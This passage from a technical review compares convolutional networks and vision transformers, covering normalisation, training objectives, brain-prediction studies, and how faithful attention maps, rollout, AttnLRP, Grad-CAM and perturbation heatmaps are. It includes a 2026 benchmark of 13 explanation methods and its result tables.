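Smaller windows cut the counts by about 40%. Switching from layer to batch normalisation then cut them by another 78% in both networks, and lowered ImageNet accuracy by only half a percentage point. So in this experiment, the type of normalisation affected the counts more than the choice between convolution and attention did.

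All three kinds of normalisation subtract a mean μ from each value x and divide by a standard deviation σ:

$$\hat{x}=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

Normalisation methods differ in which values they use to calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ. Layer normalisation uses all the channels of one image, usually at one position, and group normalisation uses groups of channels. Batch normalisation calculates μ and σ separately for each channel, over many training images, and keeps them fixed after training.

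Suppose a position has four channels with values (10, 0, 0, 0). Their mean is 2.5 and their standard deviation is about 4.33, so layer normalisation turns the 10 into about 1.73. If the first value rises to 100, the mean and standard deviation rise in proportion, so the result is still about 1.73. With batch normalisation, the mean and standard deviation stay the same, so the larger value produces a much larger output. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a few strong channels can therefore dominate the prediction. In the last block of both networks, the strongest channels stood out more with batch normalisation.

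Normalisation alone doesn't determine whether a network is compositional or disjunctive, because distillation made DeiT-S disjunctive without changing its layer normalisation. The study also didn't include a ResNet with layer normalisation, so it doesn't show whether adding it would make an older CNN compositional.

Their second method, *cross-testing*, checks whether two networks rely on the same regions. They make a heatmap with one network, reveal the image to a second network starting with the most important pixels, and measure how much confidence the second network regains on average as more pixels appear. On a scale from 0 for the blurred image to 1 for the original, ConvNeXt-T scored 0.82 with ResNet-50's heatmaps, while ResNet-50 scored 0.72 with ConvNeXt-T's. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that older CNNs use a subset of the features that newer networks use. Another possibility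 is that newer networks are better at recognising partly hidden objects.

In this test, the ConvNeXts formed a group separate from both the older CNNs and the transformers. The version with batch normalisation was also in that group, so normalisation seems to affect how a network combines regions more than which regions it uses. But with a different heatmap method, ConvNeXt-T was closer to the transformers.

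These results affect how an auditor should test a skin-cancer model. If the model is disjunctive, either the lesion or the ruler alone is enough to produce its answer, so covering the ruler may not change that answer. The auditor should therefore also test the model with the lesion covered and the ruler visible.

They also show why it is risky to attribute every difference between a ResNet and a ViT to attention. *Temporal Slowness in Central Vision Drives Semantic Object Learning* (2026) compared layers of both with a record of which objects tend to occur together. The ViT matched this record well by layers 6 to 8, while the ResNet matched it similarly well only in deeper layers. The paper suggests that global attention may be responsible, but comparing two trained networks can't separate the effect of attention from the effects of the other components that differ.

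### How the training objective changes a ViT

Training alone can change how a ViT's attention is distributed. *Teaching Matters* compared six ViT-B/16 models, which share an architecture but were trained differently. In the later layers of DINO and MoCo, which were trained by comparing views of an image, the CLS token's attention mostly covered foreground objects. The two models trained to reconstruct hidden parts of an image attended more widely. In the models trained on labels or captions, attention formed sparse, repeating patterns with no apparent relation to the scene.

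The final representations also varied with the training objective. DINO and MoCo produced representations more like the label-trained model's than the reconstruction models did. But the label-trained model had learned from the larger version of ImageNet and CLIP from captioned web images, so differences in training data may explain some of the variation.

In all six models, some heads attended to a spot slightly offset from each token, always in the same direction. A convolutional filter can do this easily because it has a separate weight for each neighbour. A head that attends equally in all directions can detect that an eye is near a nose, but not that the eye is above the nose. *Teaching Matters* argues that ViTs need these offset heads. They appeared under every training objective, which suggests that they don't depend on a particular kind of training, but only removing them would show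 whether ViTs need them.

### Does the objective matter more than the architecture?

*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* compared 24 CNNs and 40 transformers on 23 image datasets. For each dataset, the researchers calculated CKA between the final representations of every pair of models. They checked whether the pairs most alike on one dataset were also most alike on another. The average correlation between datasets was 0.756, so the ranking of pairs mostly carried over, but not reliably enough to assume that it will.

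The correlation was highest among self-supervised models and lowest between supervised and image-text models. CNNs and transformers didn't differ significantly, though pairs with one of each were slightly less consistent. In a plot of the models by similarity, most of the image-text and self-supervised models grouped by training objective, with no obvious grouping by architecture.

This need not conflict with Wu and colleagues' result that CKA separates CNNs from transformers. Their models were all trained on the same dataset, while the 64 models were trained on very different amounts and kinds of data. Such variation can hide a difference due to architecture that is clear among similarly trained models.

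In the larger comparison, the training objective also varied with the data. None of the image-text models had trained on ImageNet, and only they had trained on the largest datasets, so the study can't fully separate the effect of captions from the effect of billions of images. It also compared only final representations, so it doesn't test whether representations change more gradually from layer to layer in a ViT than in a convolutional network.

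Medical image datasets were among the least consistent. If a ResNet and a ViT have similar representations of ImageNet images, an auditor shouldn't assume their representations of skin lesions are also similar.

### How much depends on the amount of data?

Raghu and colleagues trained ViTs on parts of JFT-300M and used CKA to compare each layer with the same layer of a model trained on the full set. With only 3% of the images, about 9 million, the lower layers already closely resembled those of the fully trained model. The upper layers needed much more data, especially in the larger ViT-L/16. However, high CKA between early layers is weak evidence that their representations are similar, as Davari and colleagues showed in a test with an untrained network.

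They also trained linear probes on ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14, using ten labelled ImageNet images per class. Probes on the models trained on JFT-300M were much more accurate than probes on those trained only on ImageNet, even in the middle layers, with a gap of about 30 percentage points. The training data therefore affects more than the last layers of a large ViT, though part of the gap could come from the early recipe for training ViTs on ImageNet.

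Even when both families were trained on JFT-300M, probes performed better on the middle layers of the larger ViTs than on those of the ResNets. Extra training data can't explain this gap, but model size could, because the ViTs that stood out were also the largest.

### The brain as an outside comparison

The two families can be compared by measuring each against the same third system, such as the human brain. Researchers show people photographs while recording their brain activity, then test how well each network's representations predict the recordings.

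Conwell et al. (2021), in *What Can 5.17 Billion Regression Fits Tell Us About Artificial Models*, tested how well 72 networks predicted activity in 16 regions of the human visual system. They found that even removing convolution altogether made very little difference to the predictions, while the training task had clear effects. A larger study by Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024) controlled the training more closely. According to *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (Baghel, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026), it found that CNNs and ViTs trained under matched conditions predicted brain scans about equally well, and that the objective and the training images mattered more than the architecture.

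Equal scores on brain comparisons don't prove that networks have the same representations. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues found that nine different architectures all predicted activity well in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a region involved in recognising objects. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, found that the parts of a network's representation that best match the brain are the ones it shares with other networks. Reducing a network's representation to fewer than ten of these shared dimensions barely changed its similarity to the brain. A comparison with the brain can therefore miss much of what distinguishes a CNN from a ViT.

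The 2024 study also used only the best-predicting layer for each brain region, and brain scans are too slow to show how a response develops. Baghel and colleagues instead used electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp, and took a measurement every 10 milliseconds. Ten people viewed 16,540 photographs used to fit the predictions and 200 used to test them. The predictions came from six CNNs and two ViTs (DINOv2 and CLIP).

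The two families differed mainly in their deeper layers and in the later part of the brain's response. In the CNNs, early layers predicted the response best, mainly between 60 and 150 milliseconds after the picture appeared, and the deepest layers did worse. The ViTs' deeper layers kept predicting the response well after about 200 milliseconds, when the brain is thought to process more abstract properties.

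Two pairs of networks helped to separate the causes. These are the correlations between predicted and actual EEG at the peak, using all layers of each network:

| What differs | Networks | Correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | ResNet-50 with labels; ResNet-50 with MoCo | 0.670; 0.673 |
| Architecture | CLIP ResNet-50; CLIP ViT, all tokens | 0.659; 0.640 |
| Architecture | CLIP ResNet-50; CLIP ViT, CLS token only | 0.659; 0.476 |

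The choice of tokens had a much larger effect than the choice of architecture or objective. Baghel and colleagues attribute the late difference to a combination of architecture and the kind of representation used. Their evidence that architecture matters is suggestive, since the two CLIP models share an objective and the ViT still predicted the late response better. But this is only one pair, and neither ViT in the study was trained on class labels.

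The comparison of deep layers may also favour the ViTs. Several of the CNNs' last layers give one summary of the whole image, while the ViTs' last layers keep a separate token for every patch. This can't be the whole explanation, because the ViTs still showed some advantage in late layers with the CLS token alone. A fairer test would compare a ResNet's last feature map before pooling with the ViT's patch tokens.

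Baghel and colleagues also suggest that training to classify makes CNNs discard information the brain keeps. This doesn't fit their results well, because the CNNs trained with MoCo and CLIP also declined in their deeper layers, although neither had learned to sort images into fixed classes.

### Which differences have which cause?

The evidence supports different answers for different claims.

| Claimed difference | Likely cause | Main reason |
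|---|---|---|
| ViT layers change more gradually | Mostly architecture | Removing skip connections from one ViT block splits its layers into two dissimilar groups |
| Late ViT tokens match their own patches better | Architecture, mainly the pooling | Average pooling makes a ViT's tokens much less local |
| ViTs add up evidence from more parts | Both | Batch normalisation or distillation from a CNN removes most of the effect |
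| CNNs use texture and ViTs use shape | Mostly training | A modern ResNet-50 keeps about as much accuracy as a ViT without local shape |
| Late attention covers the main object | Training | It varies between ViTs of the same design |
| Early ViT layers contain local heads | Partly training | Large ViTs failed to learn them from ImageNet alone with an early recipe |
| Neighbouring layers differ sharply in ConvNeXt | Not yet separated | Training without labels reduces the jumps but doesn't remove them |
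| CNNs and ViTs arrange textures differently | Not yet separated | The only CNN tested also had a different objective |
| ViTs predict later brain responses better | Not yet separated | Only one pair of networks shared an objective, and the type of output also matters |

Even where architecture is the main cause, attention is often not the part responsible. An auditor therefore needs to know a model's normalisation, pooling and training history (including whether it learned from another network), none of which the label "ViT" specifies.

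The ConvNeXt and ViT versions of DINOv3 could help with the unresolved cases because both learned from the same ViT. But DeiT-S became more like a CNN after learning from one, so the shared teacher may make these two models more alike than they would be if each had trained independently. Any difference that remains between them would be good evidence for an effect of architecture.

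## Does a transformer's attention show what its decision was based on?

In a ViT that classifies from its CLS token, every attention head computes how heavily the CLS token weights each patch, so plotting these weights on the patch grid gives a heatmap without further computation. A CNN produces nothing comparable, so a researcher has to use gradients or cover parts of the image to work out which regions mattered.

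An attention weight alone doesn't determine how much a patch affects the answer. A head's output for the CLS token is the sum of a<sub>j</sub>v<sub>j</sub> over all tokens j, so each token's effect depends on its value vector v<sub>j</sub> as well as its weight a<sub>j</sub>. Suppose one patch's value vector would add 0.5 to the score for "dog" at full weight, and another's would subtract 4. With weights of 0.6 and 0.2, the first patch adds 0.3 and the second subtracts 0.8. A heatmap of the weights would make the first patch look three times as important, although the second has the larger effect and lowers the score for "dog".

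The map also leaves out the MLPs and the skip connections, and it is the same whichever class the viewer asks about. In the upper layers, a token may contain information from many patches, so attention to a token isn't necessarily attention to the pixels at its position.

### Following attention back to the image

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, addressed this mixing with a method called *attention rollout*. Let W be a layer's attention matrix, averaged over its heads, and let X hold the tokens. If we ignore the value and output weights, attention plus the skip connection turns X into X + WX, or (W + I)X, where I is the identity matrix. Rollout halves this matrix so that its rows sum to 1 again, then multiplies the matrices of all L layers:

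$$A_l=\tfrac12 W_l+\tfrac12 I,\qquad \text{rollout}=A_L A_{L-1}\cdots A_1.$$

The CLS row of the product is the heatmap.

For example, take a CLS token and two patches. In both of two layers, the CLS token attends to itself and the patches with weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and each patch attends only to itself. Then

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.6&0.2\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.3&0.1\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

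and the CLS row of A × A is (0.36, 0.48, 0.16). Each entry is a sum over paths through the layers, as *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains. The first patch's 0.48 consists of 0.3 that enters the CLS token in the second layer and 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 that enters in the first layer and stays there.

Now suppose the first patch's value vector is zero in both layers. The patch adds nothing to the CLS token, but rollout still gives it 0.48, the highest score of the three. The do-nothing attention sinks in trained ViTs are examples of this.

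Rollout's equal weighting of attention and the skip connection is another weak assumption. Over twelve layers, it gives the path that follows only skip connections a weight of 0.5¹², or about 0.0002. But Raghu and colleagues found that a patch usually has by far the strongest effect on its own token, even late in a ViT. Rollout therefore probably overstates how much tokens mix, which would make its maps too even. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) did find nearly flat rollout maps for ViT-B/16 in *Does Explainability Transfer?*.

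Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small text transformer that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out one word at a time and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. Across 2,000 sentences, the final layer's raw attention had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with these changes, compared with 0.71 for rollout. On a larger model that classifies the sentiment of sentences, they compared both with gradients instead, and the correlations were low (0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout). They warned that their method makes many simplifying assumptions.

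### Adding the class and the value vectors

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, kept the multiplication across layers but replaced the attention weights with a class-specific quantity:

$$\bar A=I+\operatorname{mean}_h\big(\nabla A_h\odot R_h\big)^{+}.$$

For each head h, ∇A<sub>h</sub> is the gradient of the chosen class's score with respect to the attention weights. R<sub>h</sub> is the relevance each weight receives when the method passes the class score backwards through the network. The symbol ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and the plus sign keeps only positive results.

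This corrects the error in the example. Because o is the sum of a<sub>j</sub>v<sub>j</sub>, the gradient of the class score y with respect to one weight is

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}=\frac{\partial y}{\partial o}\cdot v_j.$$

If v<sub>j</sub> is zero, the gradient is zero too, and the first patch's score drops from 0.48 to 0. The gradient also differs between classes, so the method can produce separate maps for the dog and the cat in one photograph.

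On ImageNet, the maps' overlap with objects' true outlines was 62.0%, compared with 55.4% for rollout and 46.4% for the last layer's raw attention. The new quantity from the last layer alone gave 59.9%, so most of the improvement over raw attention came from the weighting and not from combining layers. Overlap with an object doesn't prove that a map shows what the decision was based on, since a network may rely on the background. But accuracy also fell faster when Chefer and colleagues masked the pixels their method rated most relevant than when they masked those rollout rated most relevant.

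The main cost is that the method discards negative evidence. If a patch lowers the score for "dog", its map can't show this.

### Dividing the whole score

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the class score and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, in proportion to what each contributed. Ideally, the total stays constant all the way to the pixels. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) derives rules for the parts of attention that the standard method handles badly.

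One rule covers the product of attention weights and values. For one query token and one channel p of a head's output, the contribution of token j is a<sub>j</sub>v<sub>jp</sub>. AttnLRP gives half of that contribution's relevance to the weight and half to the value. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the weight receives

$$R(a_j)=\sum_p\frac{a_jv_{jp}}{2\,o_p}\,R(o_p).$$

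The other rule takes relevance from the weights back through the softmax to the scores z<sub>j</sub> from which the softmax computed them:

$$R(z_j)=z_j\Big(R(a_j)-a_j\sum_k R(a_k)\Big).$$

Suppose the CLS token and the two patches have single-number values of 1, 0 and 4. With attention weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the output is 0.2 + 0 + 0.8 = 1. If this output has a relevance of 1, the second patch contributes 0.8 of it with only a fifth of the attention. Half of each contribution goes to the corresponding weight, so the weights get relevances of 0.1, 0 and 0.4.

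Scores of 0, 1.1 and 0 before the softmax would produce these weights. The softmax rule then gives the first patch 1.1 × (0 − 0.6 × 0.5) = −0.33 and the other two tokens 0. The negative sign is correct because removing the first patch would raise the other two weights to 0.5 each and the output from 1 to 2.5. The patch has no content to add, but it takes attention away from one that does. The method of Chefer and colleagues gives the patch zero.

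The size of such scores is less reliable. Adding 1 to all three softmax inputs leaves the attention weights unchanged, but the rule now gives 0, −0.63 and 0.3. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows why: the rule is equivalent to multiplying each input by its gradient. The softmax step also doesn't preserve the total. Here 0.5 goes in and −0.33 comes out, and AttnLRP assigns the difference to a constant term.

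AttnLRP improves on the attention-based methods by covering the MLPs, keeping negative evidence, and scoring individual hidden neurons as well as the input. It needs only about as much computation as one backward pass. It is less clear how much the softmax rule helps in a ViT. On ViT-B/16, AttnLRP scored 6.19 for faithfulness, and a simpler version that sends no relevance through the softmax scored 6.06. Both used an additional rule that reduces noise by favouring positive contributions in linear layers. Without that rule, the simpler version scored only 2.53, so noise reduction mattered far more than the softmax rule. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that the noise rule's strength must be adjusted carefully in ViTs.

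Position embeddings are another gap. *Revisiting LRP* argues that existing LRP methods for transformers ignore them and therefore lose part of the relevance.

### Is attention an explanation?

This question began as a dispute about language models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied networks that read a text with a recurrent layer, which passes information from word to word, and then apply a single attention layer. On film reviews, the attention weights had a rank correlation of only 0.37 with gradient-based importance. The correlation rose to about 0.65 with an encoder that processes each word separately. Attention is therefore a better guide when each token still represents only its own word, so it may be less reliable in the upper layers of a ViT, where tokens have already taken in information from other parts of the image.

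Jain and Wallace also searched for different attention weights that would leave the prediction unchanged. In one negative review, the network attended strongly to the word "waste". Moving the attention to "was" gave nearly the same output, and they argued that the two words can't both be responsible for the prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to this experiment. Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights separately for each text without changing the parts of the network that compute them, so they hadn't shown that any trained network would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. Some tasks also barely needed attention. On one set of news articles, giving every word equal weight lowered the accuracy score only from 0.964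 to 0.960, so changing the weights there reveals little about whether attention explains the network's decisions.

They then succeeded in training complete networks to make the same predictions with different attention. On film reviews, one such network scored 0.906 and the original scored 0.902. To test whether the alternative attention was equally informative, they used attention weights from both kinds of network to guide a simple model that processes each word on its own. This model scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 when every word had equal weight, and 0.700 with the alternative weights. On one of the four datasets, however, the alternative weights worked as well as the originals.

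Learned attention usually contains information about which words matter, but it may not be the only pattern that supports a prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether the explanation has to be faithful to the model or only plausible to a person. An auditor needs a faithful one. Their experiments can't settle the matter for ViTs, because ViTs have many attention layers with MLPs between them.

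Researchers who work on images still disagree about whether attention explains a transformer's decisions. *There is More to Attention* (2025) argues that explanations can help users even when they aren't strictly faithful, and presents statistically filtered attention maps that it describes as both faithful and plausible. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) treats attention maps as qualitative pictures and instead measures influence by discarding tokens. *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging* (Chung, Won and colleagues, 2025) found that attention maps generally did better than Grad-CAM, a heatmap method designed for CNNs, but worse than methods made for transformers.

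### Switching heads off

A more direct test is to remove an attention head and see what changes. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews this approach, which researchers have used mostly on language models. Kadem and Zheng recommend using attention maps to form hypotheses and interventions to test them.

Removing a single attention head requires intervening at the right point in the layer. In ViT-B/16, each layer joins the outputs of its twelve heads, 64 numbers per head, and multiplies them by an output matrix, which mixes the heads. Setting a head's 64 numbers to zero before this multiplication removes that head, but setting 64 numbers to zero afterwards removes a mixture of all twelve. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) identifies this as an easy coding mistake. It also recommends comparing each head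 with random heads and with others from the same layer, on data that wasn't used to choose the head. In the language model GPT-2 small, the effects of five heads passed these checks but weren't reliably specific to the task.

Setting a head to zero can also exaggerate its importance if the head mainly supplies a constant, as some attention sinks do. Replacing the head's output with its average over many images avoids this. Removing a head can understate its importance if another head duplicates it. If two heads each add 3 to the score for "dog" and the network needs only 2 to choose "dog", removing either head alone doesn't change the decision.

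These experiments confirm that a head with focused attention doesn't necessarily have much effect. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) describes two heads in the first layer of a transformer for data tables. Their attention was about equally concentrated, but removing one had a large effect and removing the other had almost none.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Fine-Tuned Vision Transformers on Distorted Images* (2025) removes attention heads from ViTs trained on images with irrelevant axis labels, titles and colour bars, to find the heads that respond to these distractions. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) studies models that answer a question about one image among many. It distinguishes heads that attend to the correct image from heads that add usable information about it to the tokens, and concludes that the heads responsible for finding the image do both. An attention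 map can show only whether a head attends to the correct image.

### Using attention maps in an audit

Attention maps are a sound way to describe where a head gathers information and to compare this between layers or training methods. They can also be useful as object outlines, because a researcher can check them against the true outlines without assuming anything about what the network based its decision on.

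An attention map can only suggest what to test when explaining a decision. Suppose the CLS token of a skin-cancer model attends strongly to a ruler in the photo. An auditor can cover the ruler, then cover an equally large area of plain skin instead, and compare the changes in the model's score. To test whether the ruler's influence passes through the heads that attend to it, the auditor can replace those heads' outputs with their averages and compare the effect with that of doing the same to other heads in the same layers. Even if the map shows no attention to the ruler, the auditor should still cover it, because information about it may have reached the CLS token through other patches.

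### Windowed and linear attention

Rollout needs a square attention matrix over the same tokens in every layer, and a CLS row to take the result from. Of the eight networks that Nishankar and colleagues compared, only ViT-B/16 has both. The others are a ResNet-50, which has no attention, and six newer transformers without a CLS token.

Swin has a separate attention matrix for each window instead of one for the whole image. A researcher could place the small matrices inside one large one and average the final rows instead of using a CLS row. But Swin also merges tokens between stages using learned weights, so rollout would need a further assumption about how much each original token contributes. PVT shortens the list of keys and values but not the list of queries, so its attention matrices are rectangular and rollout can't simply multiply them together.

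Linear attention changes the order of the calculation. It applies a simple function φ to the queries and keys and, apart from a normalising factor, computes

$$\phi(Q)\big(\phi(K)^{\top}V\big).$$

The part in brackets combines the keys and values first. With 64 numbers per key and value, the result is a 64 by 64 matrix, however many tokens there are. The network never computes a matrix of token-to-token weights, so there is no attention map to read. Someone could reconstruct the weights afterwards, but AttnLRP's softmax rule still wouldn't apply because there is no softmax.

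Windowed attention uses a softmax, so AttnLRP's rules could in principle work inside each window. But Nishankar and colleagues left those results blank because the published software has no specific rules for windowed attention. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) proposes a version of LRP that follows the record of operations deep-learning software already keeps for computing gradients, which could reduce the need for separate rules for each architecture.

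## Do heatmap explanations built for convolutional networks work on transformers?

Many attribution methods need no attention matrix, so they can run on a ResNet, a plain ViT, or a transformer with windowed or linear attention. But researchers developed the best-known ones on CNNs, and each relies on assumptions about how a network computes its score. If those assumptions don't hold for a ViT, the method may still produce a heatmap, but a misleading one.

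### Gradient methods

The simplest method, *saliency*, calculates the gradient of the class score F(x) with respect to each pixel and plots its absolute value. This shows which pixels would change the score most if they changed slightly. It can miss a pixel's contribution if the score has levelled off. Suppose the score for "dog" rises by 1 as a pixel's brightness goes from 0 to 1, then stays constant. At a brightness of 2, the gradient is zero, although the pixel has added 1 to the score.

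*Integrated gradients* avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image x′, often black, to the real image:

$$M(x)=(x-x')\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x}\,d\alpha.$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so the average gradient, 0.5, times the distance, 2, gives the correct attribution of 1. But attributions also depend on the baseline. With a black baseline, x − x′ is zero for every black pixel, so the darkest parts of a skin lesion receive zero attribution even if the network relies on them.

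*Input × gradient* uses no path and multiplies each pixel by its gradient. *SmoothGrad* averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the image to reduce speckle, and *VarGrad* takes their variance instead. All these methods need only gradients, so their formulas apply to a ViT unchanged.

### Why Grad-CAM fits a network that averages

*Grad-CAM* works on a layer's feature maps instead of the pixels. For a class with score y, it gives each channel k a weight, which is the average gradient over all Z positions. It then adds up the weighted channels and sets negative totals to zero:

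$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad \text{map}_{ij}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_kA^k_{ij}\Big).$$

ResNet-50 classifies from the average of its last feature grid, so every position in channel k has the same gradient, w<sub>k</sub>/Z, where w<sub>k</sub> is that channel's class weight and Z is the number of positions. Averaging the gradients, as Grad-CAM does, therefore loses no information. Before the ReLU, the map's 49 values are the exact contributions of the 49 positions to the class score, apart from a constant, although the features at a position may still depend on other parts of the image.

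In a ViT that classifies from the CLS token, the final patch tokens don't affect the class score, so their gradients are zero and a heatmap computed from them is blank. The usual workaround is to use the tokens as they enter the last layer, just after normalisation, where they can still affect the CLS token through that layer's attention. The software drops the CLS token, arranges the other 196 tokens in a 14 by 14 grid and treats each token's 768 numbers as channels.

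At that point the gradient differs between positions. Suppose a channel has the value 1 at two patches, with a gradient of 3 at the first and −3 at the second. The average gradient is zero, so the channel adds nothing to the map, even though it strongly affects the score at both patches. This can't happen in ResNet-50's last grid.

The workaround is also one of many. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists six places in a ViT layer that could supply the feature maps, which can be weighted by either the patch tokens' average gradient or the CLS token's gradient. Over twelve layers, that makes 144 combinations. For one photograph of a terrier, some of the resulting maps highlighted the dog, others highlighted its surroundings, and some looked almost like a negative of the object.

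A researcher can therefore pick whichever map looks most convincing. Wall and colleagues found that, of 175 papers that used Grad-CAM or a close relative on ViT-type models, 58% cited only methods designed for CNNs. Only 15% justified their adaptation or explicitly relied on earlier work that had adapted the method. A missing citation can leave readers unable to tell which of the many possible maps they are looking at, although it doesn't make the map wrong.

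### Covering parts of the image

Perturbation methods change the image and record the score, so they need no access to the network's layers. *Occlusion* slides a grey or black square across the image and plots how far the score falls at each place. *RISE* covers random parts of the image thousands of times and averages the masks, weighted by the score:

$$M=\frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[m]}\sum_{i=1}^{N}F(x\odot m_i)\,m_i.$$

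Each mask m<sub>i</sub> is 1 where the image stays visible and 0 elsewhere, so pixels that tend to be visible when the score is high get high values. *LIME* divides the image into segments, hides random combinations of them, and fits a linear model that predicts the score from which segments are visible. The linear model's coefficients form the heatmap.

Methods that cover parts of an image assume that the network treats a covered region as missing, rather than as a black square. They can also miss a region's importance if another region provides enough evidence for the same answer.

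### The 2026 benchmark

In August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues published a comparison of 13 heatmap methods on eight networks. They tested every network on the same 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with object outlines. The networks were ResNet-50, ViT-B/16, Swin, PVT, MaxViT (which attends within blocks and across a sparse grid), the hybrid MobileViT, and two sizes of EfficientViT, which uses linear attention. They compared the methods on localisation, robustness, faithfulness, concentration and computing time.

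For localisation, the researchers used two scores. The *pointing game* counts how often a map's single highest pixel falls inside a rectangle around the object. The second score is the share of the map's total value that lies inside the object's exact outline. In this table, the outline score is in brackets where they calculated it:

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
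| Saliency | 0.82 (0.44) | 0.65 (0.30) | 0.62 (0.29) | 0.66 (0.38) |
| Integrated gradients | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Input × gradient | 0.86 (0.44) | 0.64 (0.31) | 0.67 (0.31) | 0.64 (0.39) |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 (0.46) | 0.85 (0.40) | 0.79 (0.37) | 0.92 (0.45) |
| VarGrad | 0.98 (0.58) | 0.76 (0.40) | 0.71 (0.39) | 0.92 (0.57) |
| GradientSHAP | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 (0.58) | 0.93 (0.56) | 1.00 (0.51) | 0.55 (0.27) |
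| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 (0.51) | 0.49 (0.44) | 1.00 (0.50) | 0.56 (0.30) |
| Occlusion | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| RISE | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| LIME | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| AttnLRP | – | 0.83 | – | – |
| Attention rollout | – | 0.64 | – | – |
| Random | 0.61 (0.18) | 0.61 (0.18) | 0.61 (0.18) | 0.61 (0.18) |

The pointing game inflates the scores of almost every method because the rectangles cover 59% of the image on average. A random pixel scores about 0.6, and a map that always peaks near the centre scores higher. The exact outlines cover only 18% of the image, so less than a third of the area inside the rectangles belongs to an object.

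Grad-CAM gets 0.51 on Swin with the outline score, down from a perfect 1.00 with the other score. The best outline score on any of the eight networks is 0.60, for Grad-CAM on MaxViT, though only six methods were evaluated this way. Part of the drop comes from low resolution. Each cell in a 7 by 7 map is 32 pixels wide, so even correctly placed cells spill over an object's edges. Neither score measures faithfulness.

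Grad-CAM works nearly as well on ViT-B/16 as on ResNet-50, with outline scores of 0.56 and 0.58. It fails on EfficientViT-B2, even though that model still has a 7 by 7 final grid. Nishankar and colleagues attribute the failure to linear attention spreading information across the whole grid. In a check of 20 images, the strength of EfficientViT-B2's final features varied about half as much between positions as in Swin. Grad-CAM may therefore identify the cells that contributed most to the model's score, even though those cells no longer represent their own part of the image.

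### Stable maps and unstable ones

To measure robustness, the researchers altered each image slightly three times and took the largest change in the heatmap. Lower values mean more stable maps:

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 | Time per map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.77 | 2.69 | 1.24 | 0.93 | 32 ms |
| Integrated gradients | 0.89 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.75 | 480 ms |
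| Input × gradient | 0.91 | 3.29 | 1.39 | 1.06 | 22 ms |
| SmoothGrad | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 21 ms |
| VarGrad | 0.61 | 16.41 | 73.49 | 0.74 | 40 ms |
| GradientSHAP | 0.96 | 1.42 | 1.61 | 1.12 | 33 ms |
| Grad-CAM | 0.27 | 1.94 | 0.20 | 1.70 | 27 ms |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.19 | 17.18 | 0.21 | 1.68 | 24 ms |
| Occlusion | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.45 | 0.95 | 11,011 ms |
| RISE | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 670 ms |
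| LIME | 1.31 | 1.68 | 1.90 | 1.63 | 1,488 ms |
| AttnLRP | – | 0.93 | – | – | 57 ms |
| Attention rollout | – | 0.09 | – | – | 41 ms |

Rollout is the most stable method on ViT-B/16, but its pointing score of 0.64 is close to random. A nearly flat map can be stable simply because little in it can change, so stability alone is not a reason to trust a heatmap.

Grad-CAM++ became far less stable on ViT-B/16, and its pointing score fell from 0.97 to 0.49. It differs from Grad-CAM in giving each position its own weight:

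$$\alpha^k_{ij}=\frac{\dfrac{\partial^2y}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2}}{2\dfrac{\partial^2y}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2}+\sum_{a,b}A^k_{ab}\dfrac{\partial^3y}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^3}}.$$

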